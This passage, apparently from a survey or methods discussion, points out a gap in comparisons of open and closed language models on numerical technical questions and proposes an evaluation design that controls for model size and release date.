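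None of these comparisons tests the largest current open models against current closed ones on technical numbers, with and without sources. *OWE-Bench* comes closest in design, since it runs the open GLM-5.3 alongside Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but its tasks are long engineering projects rather than questions with numerical answers. To separate the effect of openness from the effects of model size and release date, an evaluator could give every model the same extracted text, choose open and closed models released within a few months of each other, and include several sizes from one open family.
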